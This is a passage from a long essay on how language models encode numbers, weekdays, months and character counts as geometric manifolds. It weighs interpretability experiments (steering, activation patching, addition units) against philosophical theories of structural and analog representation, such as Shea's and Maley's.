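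The questions the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes where the model had too few rules. On the questions it got wrong, the units pushed less strongly toward the correct answer. Some units also failed to respond to questions that met their conditions.

The disagreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark is smaller than it appears, because the same unit can fit both descriptions. A unit that is active when the answer ends in 5 implements a rule about last digits, but it also detects an angle of 180 degrees on the circle with period 10. Similarly, the rule "the first number is even" corresponds to one side of the circle with period 2, and a range such as 150 to 180 could come from the line or the circle with the longest period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them only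 part of the mechanism.

The two accounts still differ about the first of Shea's conditions. If the units cover the circles evenly, rotating a number's point by a given angle has the same effect wherever the point starts, and the arrangement of numbers on the circles helps explain the answers. If the rules are a patchwork with gaps, the effect depends on which numbers are involved. Each unit is then a detector of the kind that Ramsey refused to call a representation, and the arrangement explains little about the answers. The missed cases favor the patchwork, though the success of the fitted waves suggests that it is not very uneven.

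One could compare the accounts by rotating the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 as if the number had increased by 2, while leaving the line and the slowest circle unchanged. With even coverage, the last digit of the answer should rise by 2 for nearly every pair of numbers, with 8 and 9 going to 0 and 1. A patchwork should produce this result for only some pairs. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. When they set the angles to those of a chosen sum, the answer moved towards that sum, even in questions about months, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold.

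For now, the bag of heuristics doesn't count as a structural representation on its own, because a list of separate rules doesn't require any relation among the numbers. It would count as one only if the rules turn out to be how the model reads the circles.

### Why different models have similar number codes

Models from different companies encode numbers in much the same way. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the distances between number tokens matched more closely across pairs of models than the distances between randomly chosen pieces of words did, although some models, especially in Microsoft's Phi family, fitted less well. The strongest frequencies were also the same. The models differ in design, but all learn from text in which numbers are written in base ten, which plausibly explains the periods of 2, 5 and 10.

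Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because a network can also get such periods from learning to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) varied the models' design, training method, task and tokenization. In models trained from scratch on addition, tokenization determined whether Fourier features emerged. One possible reason is that a model that receives "37" as one token has to work out that it ends in 7, while a model that receives "3" and "7" separately already has the last digit.

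*Convergent Evolution* also reports that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in functional structure. A Fourier transform could hide such a difference. Suppose one model places the numbers evenly around circles with periods of 10, 5 and 2, while another only marks the multiples of ten along a single direction. Both models' Fourier spectra will have peaks at periods of 10, 5 and 2. But the second model gives 3 and 7 the same value, so no later process could use that direction to add them.

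Similar codes in two models therefore don't establish that either model meets Shea's conditions. The comparisons of distances and frequencies concern the tokens as they enter the model, before it has calculated anything. But in the small networks, researchers could trace the circles from the input to the answer and break the addition by removing them.

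## Whether a language model uses its weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their weekday and month circles by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as right if the correct day or month scored higher than all the others. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions right. Neither model could do the same arithmetic when it was written with numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

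### Writing a new day onto the circle

A transformer has a separate activation for each token at every layer. Engels and colleagues changed the activation for the starting day or month, such as the token "Monday":

1. They reduced the activations at that token to their five leading principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the idealised ring.
2. They chose a different day and wrote the coordinates of its point on the ring into the activation.
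3. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, so that nothing else at that token in that layer could identify the original day.

The researchers calculated the new coordinates from the formula for the ring, not from the model's activity on a question about the other day. In the early layers, setting these two coordinates still shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from such a question. This usually worked better than copying the five principal components, but that comparison favours the ring because the researchers left the rest of the activation unchanged when they copied the components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

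The plane that the researchers found by grouping SAE directions also worked. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the difference was −2.58 with the fitted ring and −2.01 with the SAE plane. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted ring gave 0.03. The SAE plane therefore seems to be a feature of the model rather than a product of fitting a circle to one layer.

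Engels and colleagues also tested points at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the ring's radius from its center. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks".

The experiments support a weaker conclusion because they are a thorough position test, which a network with stored answers would also pass. The relation test requires the answer to turn with the starting point. Replacing one day with another can't establish this, because it turns the starting point only by whole steps. At finer angles, the researchers recorded which word scored highest but not the angle of the answer's activation, and Gupta and colleagues found that the answer changes in steps under early steering.

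### Six plus eight is fourteen, and fourteen is February

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does not turn the month circle half way round, which would take it straight from August to February.

They asked the model to add as much as two full cycles to months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, and also gave it ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. For each part of the calculation, they searched for a small set of directions that carried only that part. For instance, copying the activation along the directions for the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change April to October and give December.

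The researchers could replace the starting month, day or hour in this way at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, and could separately replace the number to be added. Each replacement gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99 per cent of test cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for replacing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The researchers could now replace the result as a whole, with success rates of 85 per cent for months, 94 for hours and 98 for weekdays. The model therefore combines the two inputs mostly in this MLP.

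Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the result was a month or a number. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. When they instead copied the result of "six months after August" into a sum, the model wrote "14", not "2" or "February". Copies of this second kind produced the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They never made the name of a month more likely.

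A month circle has one point for September, so it can't distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 21. The copied results did distinguish them. The answers that were 100 too high may have occurred because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so that part of the number is missing.

The model sometimes gets the sum right but the month wrong. "Twenty months after October" requires 20 + 10 = 30, which corresponds to June. When the model answered month questions like this one incorrectly, copying the result into a sum still produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. The model's accuracy falls sharply as converting the total to a month becomes harder.

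| Sum before conversion | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the first cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Within the second | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| Within the third | 31 | 25 | 18 |

Feucht and colleagues take this decline as further evidence against rotation, since moving four months round a circle should be no harder from November than from January. The decline is weaker evidence than the copying experiments, because Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and 78 of the 144 run past December. The two studies used different versions of Llama, wording and scoring. Changing only the wording lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on additions of up to twelve months from 81 per cent with the standard question to 19 per cent when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth.

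### The 28 addition units

The sum at layer 18 lies on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the number helix in GPT-J. The numbers 2 and 14 would both be at 60 degrees on a circle of months, but on the circle with period 10 they are at 72 and 144 degrees.

Feucht and colleagues traced these circles to 28 units in the layer 18 MLP, or 0.2 per cent of the total. They picked the units whose output overlapped most with the directions that carried the results of ordinary sums. By the same criterion, 16 units mattered for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28. The next table gives the model's accuracy in per cent with and without these units, for additions of up to one cycle.

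| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in that MLP | Without the 28 | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Ordinary sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The 28 units account for nearly all of this MLP's contribution to answers about weekdays and months. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

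Each unit takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28, one reading responds mainly to the starting time and the other to the number to be added. For example, one unit's first reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its second to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The Clock algorithm needs such products, but Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize about the purpose of the split. Together, units with the same period point towards the sum on their circle. Two units mark whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two moves some probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

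These units are the closest known counterparts in a language model to the neurons that shift a fly's compass, but they rotate circles of numbers rather than the circle of months. The researchers removed them only on questions that need addition, so we don't know whether the model could still recognise a month without them.

When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "five days after Monday" into a sum, the model tended to write "10", as if Monday were 5. When they steered the number circles directly, they got the best results by treating Saturday as 0. They say they have no good explanation for either numbering, and suggest that weekdays lack a standard one. The two numberings are more compatible than they look, because for weekdays the model relies mainly on the circles that register the last digit. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12, and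 the last digits are 0, 1 and 2, just as they are when Saturday is 0.

The week's symmetry allows the days to be numbered in more than one way, and this is a real example. A researcher who knew only that the model adds numbers would have no reason to expect 5 rather than 1.

The study covers only one model, and Mistral 7B may work differently. It also covers only addition, not questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there from July to September?" The researchers did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. Directly steering the number circles worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

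### The circle of answers

Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the sum was ready at layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues studied the activations at this token in layer 28 of the same model. They compared their curve through these activations with one through the model's outputs.

For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days, with one more entry for all other words. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, as

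√(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The model puts most of the probability on the right day and much of the rest on the days next to it, so the probability lists for Monday to Sunday form a loop too. Wurgaft and colleagues then correlated distances along this loop with distances between activations, which they measured both along the activation curve and in a straight line.

| | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
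| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. But the higher correlations are easy to obtain, because the researchers drew both curves through the days in calendar order. Even if each day's activation lay at right angles to all the others, with no order among them, Wednesday would be twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is along a closed curve drawn from Monday to Sunday. If the outputs formed an even loop, the correlation would then be close to 1.

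The straight-line figures are more informative because they don't depend on the curve through the activations. If the days and months were evenly spaced on flat rings, straight-line distances would correlate with distances round the loop at about 0.99 for the seven days and 0.97 for the twelve months. The weekdays come fairly close to this, but the months' correlation of 0.53 is far below what a flat ring would give, even allowing for some unevenness in the outputs.

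Wurgaft and colleagues also steered the model between every pair of days by replacing the activation with each of 50 points along a path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and around the middle of some paths all unrelated words together were more probable than any single answer. For weekdays, a score for how far the outputs strayed from the loop of normal outputs averaged 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. For months, the averages were 0.36 and 1.09.

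This is good evidence that steering works better along a curved path. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the week as a ring, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. If seven unrelated activations each produced the name of one day, a researcher who joined them in calendar order would get the same sequence of answers.

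The jumps on the straight line may even count against a flat ring. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the line across the idealised ring is 0.22 from the centre, and the nearest days are Tuesday and Wednesday, so a readout that picked the nearest day would give the names in order. The jumps would be easier to explain if each day also had a direction of its own, because the halfway point would then have half of Monday's direction, half of Thursday's, and none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's.

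Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a path along the loop of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with R² values of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. They did not have to choose the path through activation space in advance, although any such path has to include activations that produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks whose answers are the concepts themselves, so the outputs show the structure directly.

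### One question, three representations

The three studies can all be right, because they examined different places in the model. Their combined results suggest that the model processes "six months after August" in the following stages.

| Place | Layers | What the activation identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token "August" | Early layers, until the model copies the month onward at about 15 to 17 | August |
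| The last token | 18 | 14 |
| The last token | About 22 to 28 | February |

Engels and colleagues studied the first stage in closely related models, so the table relies on the assumption that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B calculate in a similar way. Moving a month on the early circle would then change the number that enters the sum, and therefore the answer, even if the model never rotates that circle.

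The model also has to get from the circle to the number. The circle with period 10 and the odd-even distinction require waves with more than one cycle a year. A fixed weighted sum of a month's two coordinates can only give a wave with one cycle a year. So if the circle is the only source of information about the month, as it was in the experiments of Engels and colleagues, later layers must apply a nonlinear step. A separate rule for each month would be enough, and it wouldn't use the fact that August is next to September.

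All three stages pass a position test, since changing the activation changes the answer in the predicted way, but they differ on the relation test. At the first stage, the answers fit a relation between numbers at least as well as a rotation of months, and no experiment has shown that the model uses the rotation. At layer 18, the same units combine many different pairs of inputs in four tasks, which is strong evidence that the model is sensitive to addition in general. A cleaner test would rotate the number circles for the starting month by a fixed amount and check whether those for the sum rotated by the same amount. Feucht and colleagues set the angles of the sum directly, so their experiment was another position test. By layer 28, the addition is complete, and the remaining layers only convert the activation into a word.

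### What the activations represent at each stage

On Shea's account, the content at the token "August" should be August, because the activation's correspondence with August rather than July explains the model's success. The order of the months on the circle explains nothing further about its success on these questions, so a structural theory can assign no content here beyond the direction label "August". The circle resembles the honeybee dances, which also have an order that nothing uses. The order could matter to the content in another task, such as deciding which of two months is closer to May, if the model turned out to compare positions on the circle.

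A structural theory can assign the number 14 at layer 18, the stage where the theory is most useful. Addition is the relation that explains the right answers, and the copying experiments rule out both the remainder 2 and the month February with no year attached. They don't so easily rule out "February of next year", which is the fourteenth month from the start of this year. Questions about months can't distinguish the two. The number seems the better choice, because the same units also compute hours and ordinary sums.

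A label for one direction could easily miss this. Suppose a unit is most active for sums that end in 4. In questions about months, those sums are 4, 14, 24 and 34, so a labeller who read only these texts would see the answers April, February, December and October, and the unit would seem to have no single meaning. If the texts also included ordinary sums, the labeller could correctly write "the total ends in 4". That label would still leave out how the model gets from 6 and 8 to 14, which the structure of the circles explains.

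Near the output, the activation could represent February or only that the next word is "February". Both descriptions fit the steering results, and a label could use either. The activation's position on the loop also indicates that January and March are the most likely alternatives. Whether this information is part of the content depends on whether it helps the model. When a question has one right answer, the model gains nothing by putting its leftover probability on March instead of August. It might help in ordinary text, where a writer who doesn't say "February" could well say "March", but Wurgaft and colleagues tested the months only on questions with a single correct answer.

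## Analog magnitudes and how specific their content is

Some feature manifolds encode quantities such as length, duration or number. An estimate of a quantity can be nearly right, whereas an answer such as "February" is either right or wrong. Because activations are noisy, the same quantity is encoded at slightly different points on different occasions, which raises the question of how specific the content of a single point is. A curve that encodes a quantity looks like a case of analog representation, in which a magnitude of the vehicle varies systematically with the magnitude represented, but philosophers disagree about what analog representation requires.

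### What makes a representation analog

The column in a mercury thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises. When the display of a digital thermometer changes from "14" to "15", neither pattern is greater than the other. On one older view, a system is analog if there is always a further state between any two of its states. In 2011 Maley defended a different view, on which being analog requires one magnitude to rise or fall with another, smoothly or in steps. Maley therefore counts a clock with a ticking hand as analog.

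Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* defends the claim in its title and gives a definition meant to cover both kinds of representation. Let Q be the quantity represented and P the property that represents it. P must be a function of Q that never reverses direction. Any increase in P reflects an increase in Q, but Q may increase by up to an amount r, the resolution, without changing P. If a thermometer's column moves only in whole centimetres, one for each degree, 22.3 and 22.8 degrees give the same height. This doesn't mean that the temperatures come in one-degree steps. Likewise, two stopwatches with different resolutions both measure elapsed time.

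The definition is awkward for a circle because it requires both quantities to have a total order, meaning that one of any two different amounts is greater. On the weekday ring, the angle rises from 0 degrees at Monday to 308.6 degrees at Sunday, then returns to 0 at the next Monday. Cutting the ring between Sunday and Monday would restore the order, but would put these adjacent days at opposite ends.

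The ring fits the definition better if we treat the cosine and sine of a day's angle separately. The cosine falls steadily as the day gets further from Monday in either direction, so it can be an analog representation of closeness to Monday. The sine can represent closeness to a moment 1.75 days later. Maley accepts a similar case, in which brain cells fire fastest for an edge at one angle and more slowly as the edge turns either way. The ring then represents two magnitudes that together determine the day, but neither magnitude is the day of the week, and the choice of axes is arbitrary.

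Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, drop the requirement that analog representation involve magnitudes. One hue isn't greater than another, they point out, yet a photograph that represents hues by hues is clearly analog. They look instead at the rule that assigns contents. Two maps might use the same 100 shades of red for the same 100 population densities, but on the first someone assigned each shade separately, while the second follows a rule that darker shades represent denser populations. Only the second map is analog, even if every shade has the same content on both.

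One account uses three measures of how analog a system is. Mirroring is the share of the system left after one removes the elements that break the match between its structure and the structure of what it represents. Mass is the number of elements one can tell apart by their relations alone. Purity is mass divided by the sum of mass and the number of distinctions that don't depend on structure. For example, suppose ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes that stand for three ranges of population. The sizes form a structure and the letters don't, so mass is 3 and purity is 3/(3 + 10), or about 0.23.

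With the rule "one step anticlockwise is the next day", the weekday ring scores 1 for mirroring, 1 for purity and 7 for mass. This makes it "perfectly analog", like the hand clocks Lee and colleagues give as examples. But the scores don't show that the ring's rule leaves seven ways to match days with positions, whereas the rule "taller is warmer" can match 100 heights with 100 temperatures in only one way. It is also unclear whether a trained network follows the rule or has learned seven separate assignments like those on the first map. Lee and colleagues leave open what a rule is, so we can't use their theory to settle this.

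Lee and colleagues also reject Maley's claim that analog and structural representation are the same. A thermometer is analog, but people don't normally read it by comparing pairs of heights. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, agrees and, like Shea, reserves "structural" for cases where computations act on the relations between vehicles. Maley prefers to describe a representation separately from the operations on it. An instrument that only averages wind speed and a bombsight that uses wind speed in a long calculation can both represent the wind by a magnitude. The dispute is partly about terminology, but Mallory's distinction is worth keeping because it separates the stepping network from the network with stored answers.

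### The number sense

The best-studied analog magnitudes in animals are those of the number sense, or approximate number system. People can judge which of two crowds of dots is larger without counting them, and so can infants and many animals. Their accuracy follows Weber's law, which Ernst Weber proposed in 1834 for the smallest difference ΔS that someone can notice in a stimulus of size S:

ΔS / S = k.

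Researchers who study number perception often describe the same pattern by the spread of an internal estimate. If the Weber fraction w is 0.15, the estimate for n dots has a standard deviation of 0.15n, which is 3 for 20 dots and 6 for 40. About two thirds of the estimates for 20 dots fall between 17 and 23, and about two thirds of those for 40 fall between 34 and 46.

Someone who compares two crowds compares two noisy estimates. If the noise follows a bell curve and the two errors are independent, the chance of choosing the larger crowd is

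Φ( (n₂ − n₁) / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Crowds | Difference | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 23 | 3 | 74% |
| 40 and 43 | 3 | 63% |
| 40 and 46 | 6 | 74% |
| 20 and 40 | 20 | 99.9% |

Performance depends on the ratio, so three extra dots help less in a larger crowd. (With w at 0.15, the difference that people detect 75 per cent of the time is also about 15 per cent, so the two uses of "Weber fraction" nearly agree.)

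A compressed code with constant noise would produce almost the same results as an uncompressed code whose noise grows with the number. Suppose the brain represents each number by its logarithm, with noise that has a constant spread of 0.15. People would then choose correctly 74 or 75 per cent of the time between 20 and 23, and 63 per cent of the time between 40 and 43. So we can't tell from choices alone whether the code is compressed or the noise grows.

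The philosopher Jacob Beck argues that Weber's law is evidence of analog representation. Noisy magnitudes would explain why comparing 40 and 43 is harder than comparing 20 and 23, while symbols like "40" and "43" give no obvious reason for the difference. But the effect also occurs with written symbols. Moyer and Landauer found in 1967 that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the numbers are close, which suggests that people convert the digits into magnitudes.

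### Twenty, about twenty, or no number

Suppose an animal sees 20 berries and enters the internal state that 23 berries would usually produce. If that state represents exactly 23, the animal is mistaken. On this reading its estimates are nearly always mistaken, because they fall within half a berry of the right number only 13 per cent of the time for 20 berries and 7 per cent for 40. If the state represents "about 23", the animal is probably right.

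Some critics argue that the number sense doesn't represent numbers, because a system that can't tell 20 from 21 isn't about either one. Others suspect that the number sense tracks the area or density of the dots. Tyler Burge has proposed that it represents magnitudes that are more basic than numbers and stand in ratios to one another, as lengths do. Rafael Núñez has suggested a separate category that he calls "quanticals".

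In 2021, Clarke and Beck defended the view that the number sense represents numbers. They replied that it can do so imprecisely, just as people can see distances imprecisely. They also argued that it represents rational numbers such as 3.5, but not irrational ones such as √2. Part of their evidence is that infants and animals respond to ratios, such as the proportion of blue to yellow objects. A critic can answer that the infants' behaviour is also consistent with their representing only a relation between two whole numbers, without any state that has 3.5 as its content.

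Beck had earlier concluded that these states lack the structure of conceptual thought, because they don't recombine as freely as sentences do. Anyone who understands "20 is less than 40" and "19 is less than 38" can also understand "38 is less than 40". But an animal with a Weber fraction of 0.15 compares the first two pairs almost perfectly and gets only 60 per cent right on the third. Describing the animal's state with the English word "thirty-eight" therefore attributes too much to it, even if the state is about a number.

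### Determinables and determinates

A distinction between properties helps to separate what a state is about from how specific its content is. Red is a way of being coloured, and scarlet is a way of being red. The logician W. E. Johnson called the more general property a determinable and the more specific one a determinate. In 2006 Eric Funkhouser proposed that the determinates of a determinable differ only along certain dimensions, which for colour are hue, saturation and brightness. A fully specific colour is a point in the space these dimensions form, and red is a region of that space.

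A manifold can be read as representing a determinable, such as *day of the week* or *number*, with each point representing a determinate of it. Noise sets how large a region of the determinable each point picks out. On this reading, "about 20" is a less specific way of being a number than 20, just as red is a less specific colour than scarlet.

The reading does explain why the shape should have as many dimensions as the determinable, however many dimensions of activation space it bends through. A ring has one and the sky sphere has two. The reading also explains why positions on the shape exclude one another, as determinates at the same level do. Nothing is scarlet and crimson all over, and a point on a ring can't be at two angles at once, whereas a list of labels would allow "Monday" and "Thursday" to both be active. Positions on the ring exclude one another only if activations stay near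 the curve.

Even on this reading, which determinable a manifold carries depends on anchors and on how the network uses the points. To say that the manifold carries *day of the week* is to say that each of its points specifies a day of the week. The determinable isn't a second message in addition to the point, since the network is in only one of the ring's states at a time.

The claim that noise widens a representation's content faces a serious objection. A bathroom scale that shows 71.4 kilograms represents 71.4 kilograms even if it is often wrong by two kilograms. Noise makes the scale less accurate but doesn't change what its reading represents. If noise did widen the content, a failing scale would come to represent "somewhere between 60 and 80 kilograms" and would be right more often as it became noisier. The disjunction problem would also return, because a noisy state's content would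 include whatever the state responded to.

One reply is that the scale has printed digits, whose meaning people have already settled. A brain state or an activation has none, so its content can be only as specific as its use makes it. This reply is supported by Shea's rule that content should be no more precise than it needs to be to explain success. An animal choosing between 20 and 40 berries succeeds if its states mean "about 20" and "about 40", and exact contents would explain nothing more.

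The reply also restores the possibility of error, because the content of the states depends on the noise that was present while evolution or learning shaped their use. If alcohol later doubles the spread of a person's estimates, the states keep their old content and are wrong more often.

A difficulty remains because even small differences between estimates help a little when a system compares two crowds. If the estimates are 20.4 and 20.6, choosing the second crowd as the larger is slightly better than guessing, so a process that rounded its estimates would do worse. The system gains from distinctions finer than its noise, and the way it uses the estimates doesn't set a boundary at 17 and 23. "About 20" may be the best description available, and there may be no fact about exactly which numbers it covers.

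The noise could also be part of what a state represents. In a comment on Clarke and Beck, the psychologist Randy Gallistel proposed that the brain encodes both a magnitude and its precision. A state could then mean "20, give or take 3", and would be inaccurate if the spread were really 6.

Measured error can also come from the method used to read the representation, rather than from the system's own noise. The sky sphere of Berdnikov and Liokumovich has large errors, but a linear map fitted to eight components may miss some of what the model encodes, so the errors don't show that the point for a star represents a wide patch of sky.

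### Counting characters towards the end of a line

We can better test the reading on a feature whose use researchers have traced. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to compute how many characters the line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Its input consists only of tokens and doesn't include the character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for lines of 15 to 150 characters.

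The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 lie along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance among them. Ten learned directions cover the curve in overlapping ranges, with about two active at most counts. For example, one responds between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The ranges get wider at higher counts, as they do in biological number perception.

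A straight line would have been a poor code for the count because, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, 150 points on a line must either be very close together or stretch so far that the largest activation is enormous. Bending the line through several dimensions keeps neighbouring points apart without making any activation much longer than the others. A linear probe still predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's success doesn't show that the code is a straight line.

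The curve also makes a comparison possible. Each line break carries the width of its line on a similar curve. An attention head scores an earlier token by transforming its activation and the current one, then taking their dot product, and it copies most from the tokens with high scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves were circles with 2 degrees per character, and that a head turned the count a further 10 degrees. With c characters so far and a width of L, the score for the line break would be

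cos(2(L − c) − 10), in degrees,

which is highest when five characters remain. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the dot product could only multiply them.

| Count | Width | Remaining | Score on circles | Product on lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.99 | 2,100 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 0.99 | 9,200 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.64 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.34 | 6,000 |

The score depends only on how many characters remain, but the product doesn't. The actual heads do something similar on the six-dimensional curve. Before a head transforms them, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets cover the range together. Near its end, the model represents the number of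 characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

This is a strong case of structural representation in a language model. A given difference between character count and line width has the same effect at many different counts, and the task requires that difference. Mallory's point that attention makes relations between activations available to later computation applies here. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and the model's line-break prediction changed. This tested the representation of position in the line. A direct test of the relation between count and width would add ten to both and check whether the prediction stayed the same.

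The determinable is *characters since the last line break*. Probes that read the count after an early layer had a root mean square error of 5 characters, so on the simplest reading, the point for 42 would represent the determinate "about 37 to 47". But a word that is one character too long doesn't fit, so the model would do better with an exact count, and more attention heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate. It seems more natural to say that both layers represent the same quantity at different resolutions, as two stopwatches can measure the same time with different precision, than that they represent different quantities.

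Gurnee and colleagues suggest treating the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the activation within the six dimensions as its confidence. If later layers used that length, the model would represent precision separately, as Gallistel proposed the brain does. Their experiments on the count don't isolate such a use of the length. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism. If such a sequence pushes an activation well away from the right count, the activation is a mistake even if its content is only approximate.

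### Whether models compress numbers as people do

Widening ranges on one curve don't show that models share the human number sense. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a closer parallel, in which activations keep numbers in order but the distances between consecutive numbers shrink as the numbers grow. But according to Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Zhu and colleagues concluded from linear probes that the number code is linear, while Levy and Geva found a separate circle for each digit.

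Cacioli compared the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers for logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for the numbers themselves. Logarithms also fit better in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic code because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

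The result is weaker evidence about circles. Sixteen of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on a circle with period 10. Cacioli planned to look for periodic codes only if the other models fitted badly, and never ran that analysis. A compressed line could therefore coexist with the circles of the number helix.

The frequency of numbers in text may explain the compression. In 500,000 documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number n falls roughly as n^−0.77. A code with limited capacity works best when most of its resolution goes to common values, which for this distribution gives an approximately logarithmic scale. The evidence is correlational, because Cacioli didn't train models on text with other number frequencies.

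A compressed vehicle can have uncompressed content. On a slide rule, the marks for 8 and 9 are closer together than those for 2 and 3, but the mark for 8 still means 8. Compression affects precision if a later process reads the positions with constant noise, so Cacioli also tested the models' choices. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama had an estimated Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites. Mistral's was 0.53, and absolute differences predicted its choices better than ratios did.

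Llama's score resembles human performance more than its pattern of choices does. It was right 75 per cent of the time when one number was 5 per cent larger than the other, and 89 per cent when one was three times the other. The formula for comparing the sizes of crowds, with a Weber fraction of 0.20, predicts 57 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. Llama does better than predicted on close comparisons and worse on easy ones, which might happen if it sometimes calculates the answer and sometimes misinterprets the question.

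Interventions give another reason for caution. At layer 5 of Llama, pushing activations along a direction for magnitude changed the model's choices about four times as much as pushing them in random directions, although the average change was under 3 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Cacioli notes that later layers might use magnitude in a way that a push along one straight direction doesn't affect. Without evidence of such a use, there is less reason to attribute structural content to layer 23 than to layer 5, even though its logarithmic pattern is stronger.

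Durations are a clear counterexample to the reading that a manifold carries a determinable. Cacioli found logarithmic patterns for durations too, but the two main models performed at chance when asked which of two durations was longer. The test mixed units, and activations for equal durations in different units were less similar than activations for different durations in the same unit. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are the same determinate of *duration*, so a curve that carried duration should put them at the same point. This curve seems to arrange expressions for durations instead.

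## Whether points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything

A curve through the seven weekday averages also passes through infinitely many points that don't belong to any day. On the idealised ring, the point at 25.7 degrees is halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday. It could stand for a time between the two days (midnight, if each day's point stands for noon) or for uncertainty about whether the day is Monday or Tuesday. It could also stand for nothing, and be on the curve only because a researcher drew the curve through the averages.

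The continuous manifold assumption rules out the last of these. Gupta and colleagues argue that it needs two kinds of evidence: that intermediate activations occur naturally, and that they affect later processing as an intermediate value would. Steering smoothly from one average to the next, as Wurgaft and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues did, can provide at most the second kind, because the researcher creates the intermediate activations.

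### Early and late on the same day

The rings that Engels and colleagues found had gaps between neighbouring days. They tested whether text could fill these gaps by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotting the layer 30 activations in the plane of the weekday ring. For each day, the activation for the early phrase lay closer to the previous day, and the activation for the late phrase lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. Engels and colleagues concluded that the model can map intermediate quantities to their expected places on the circle.

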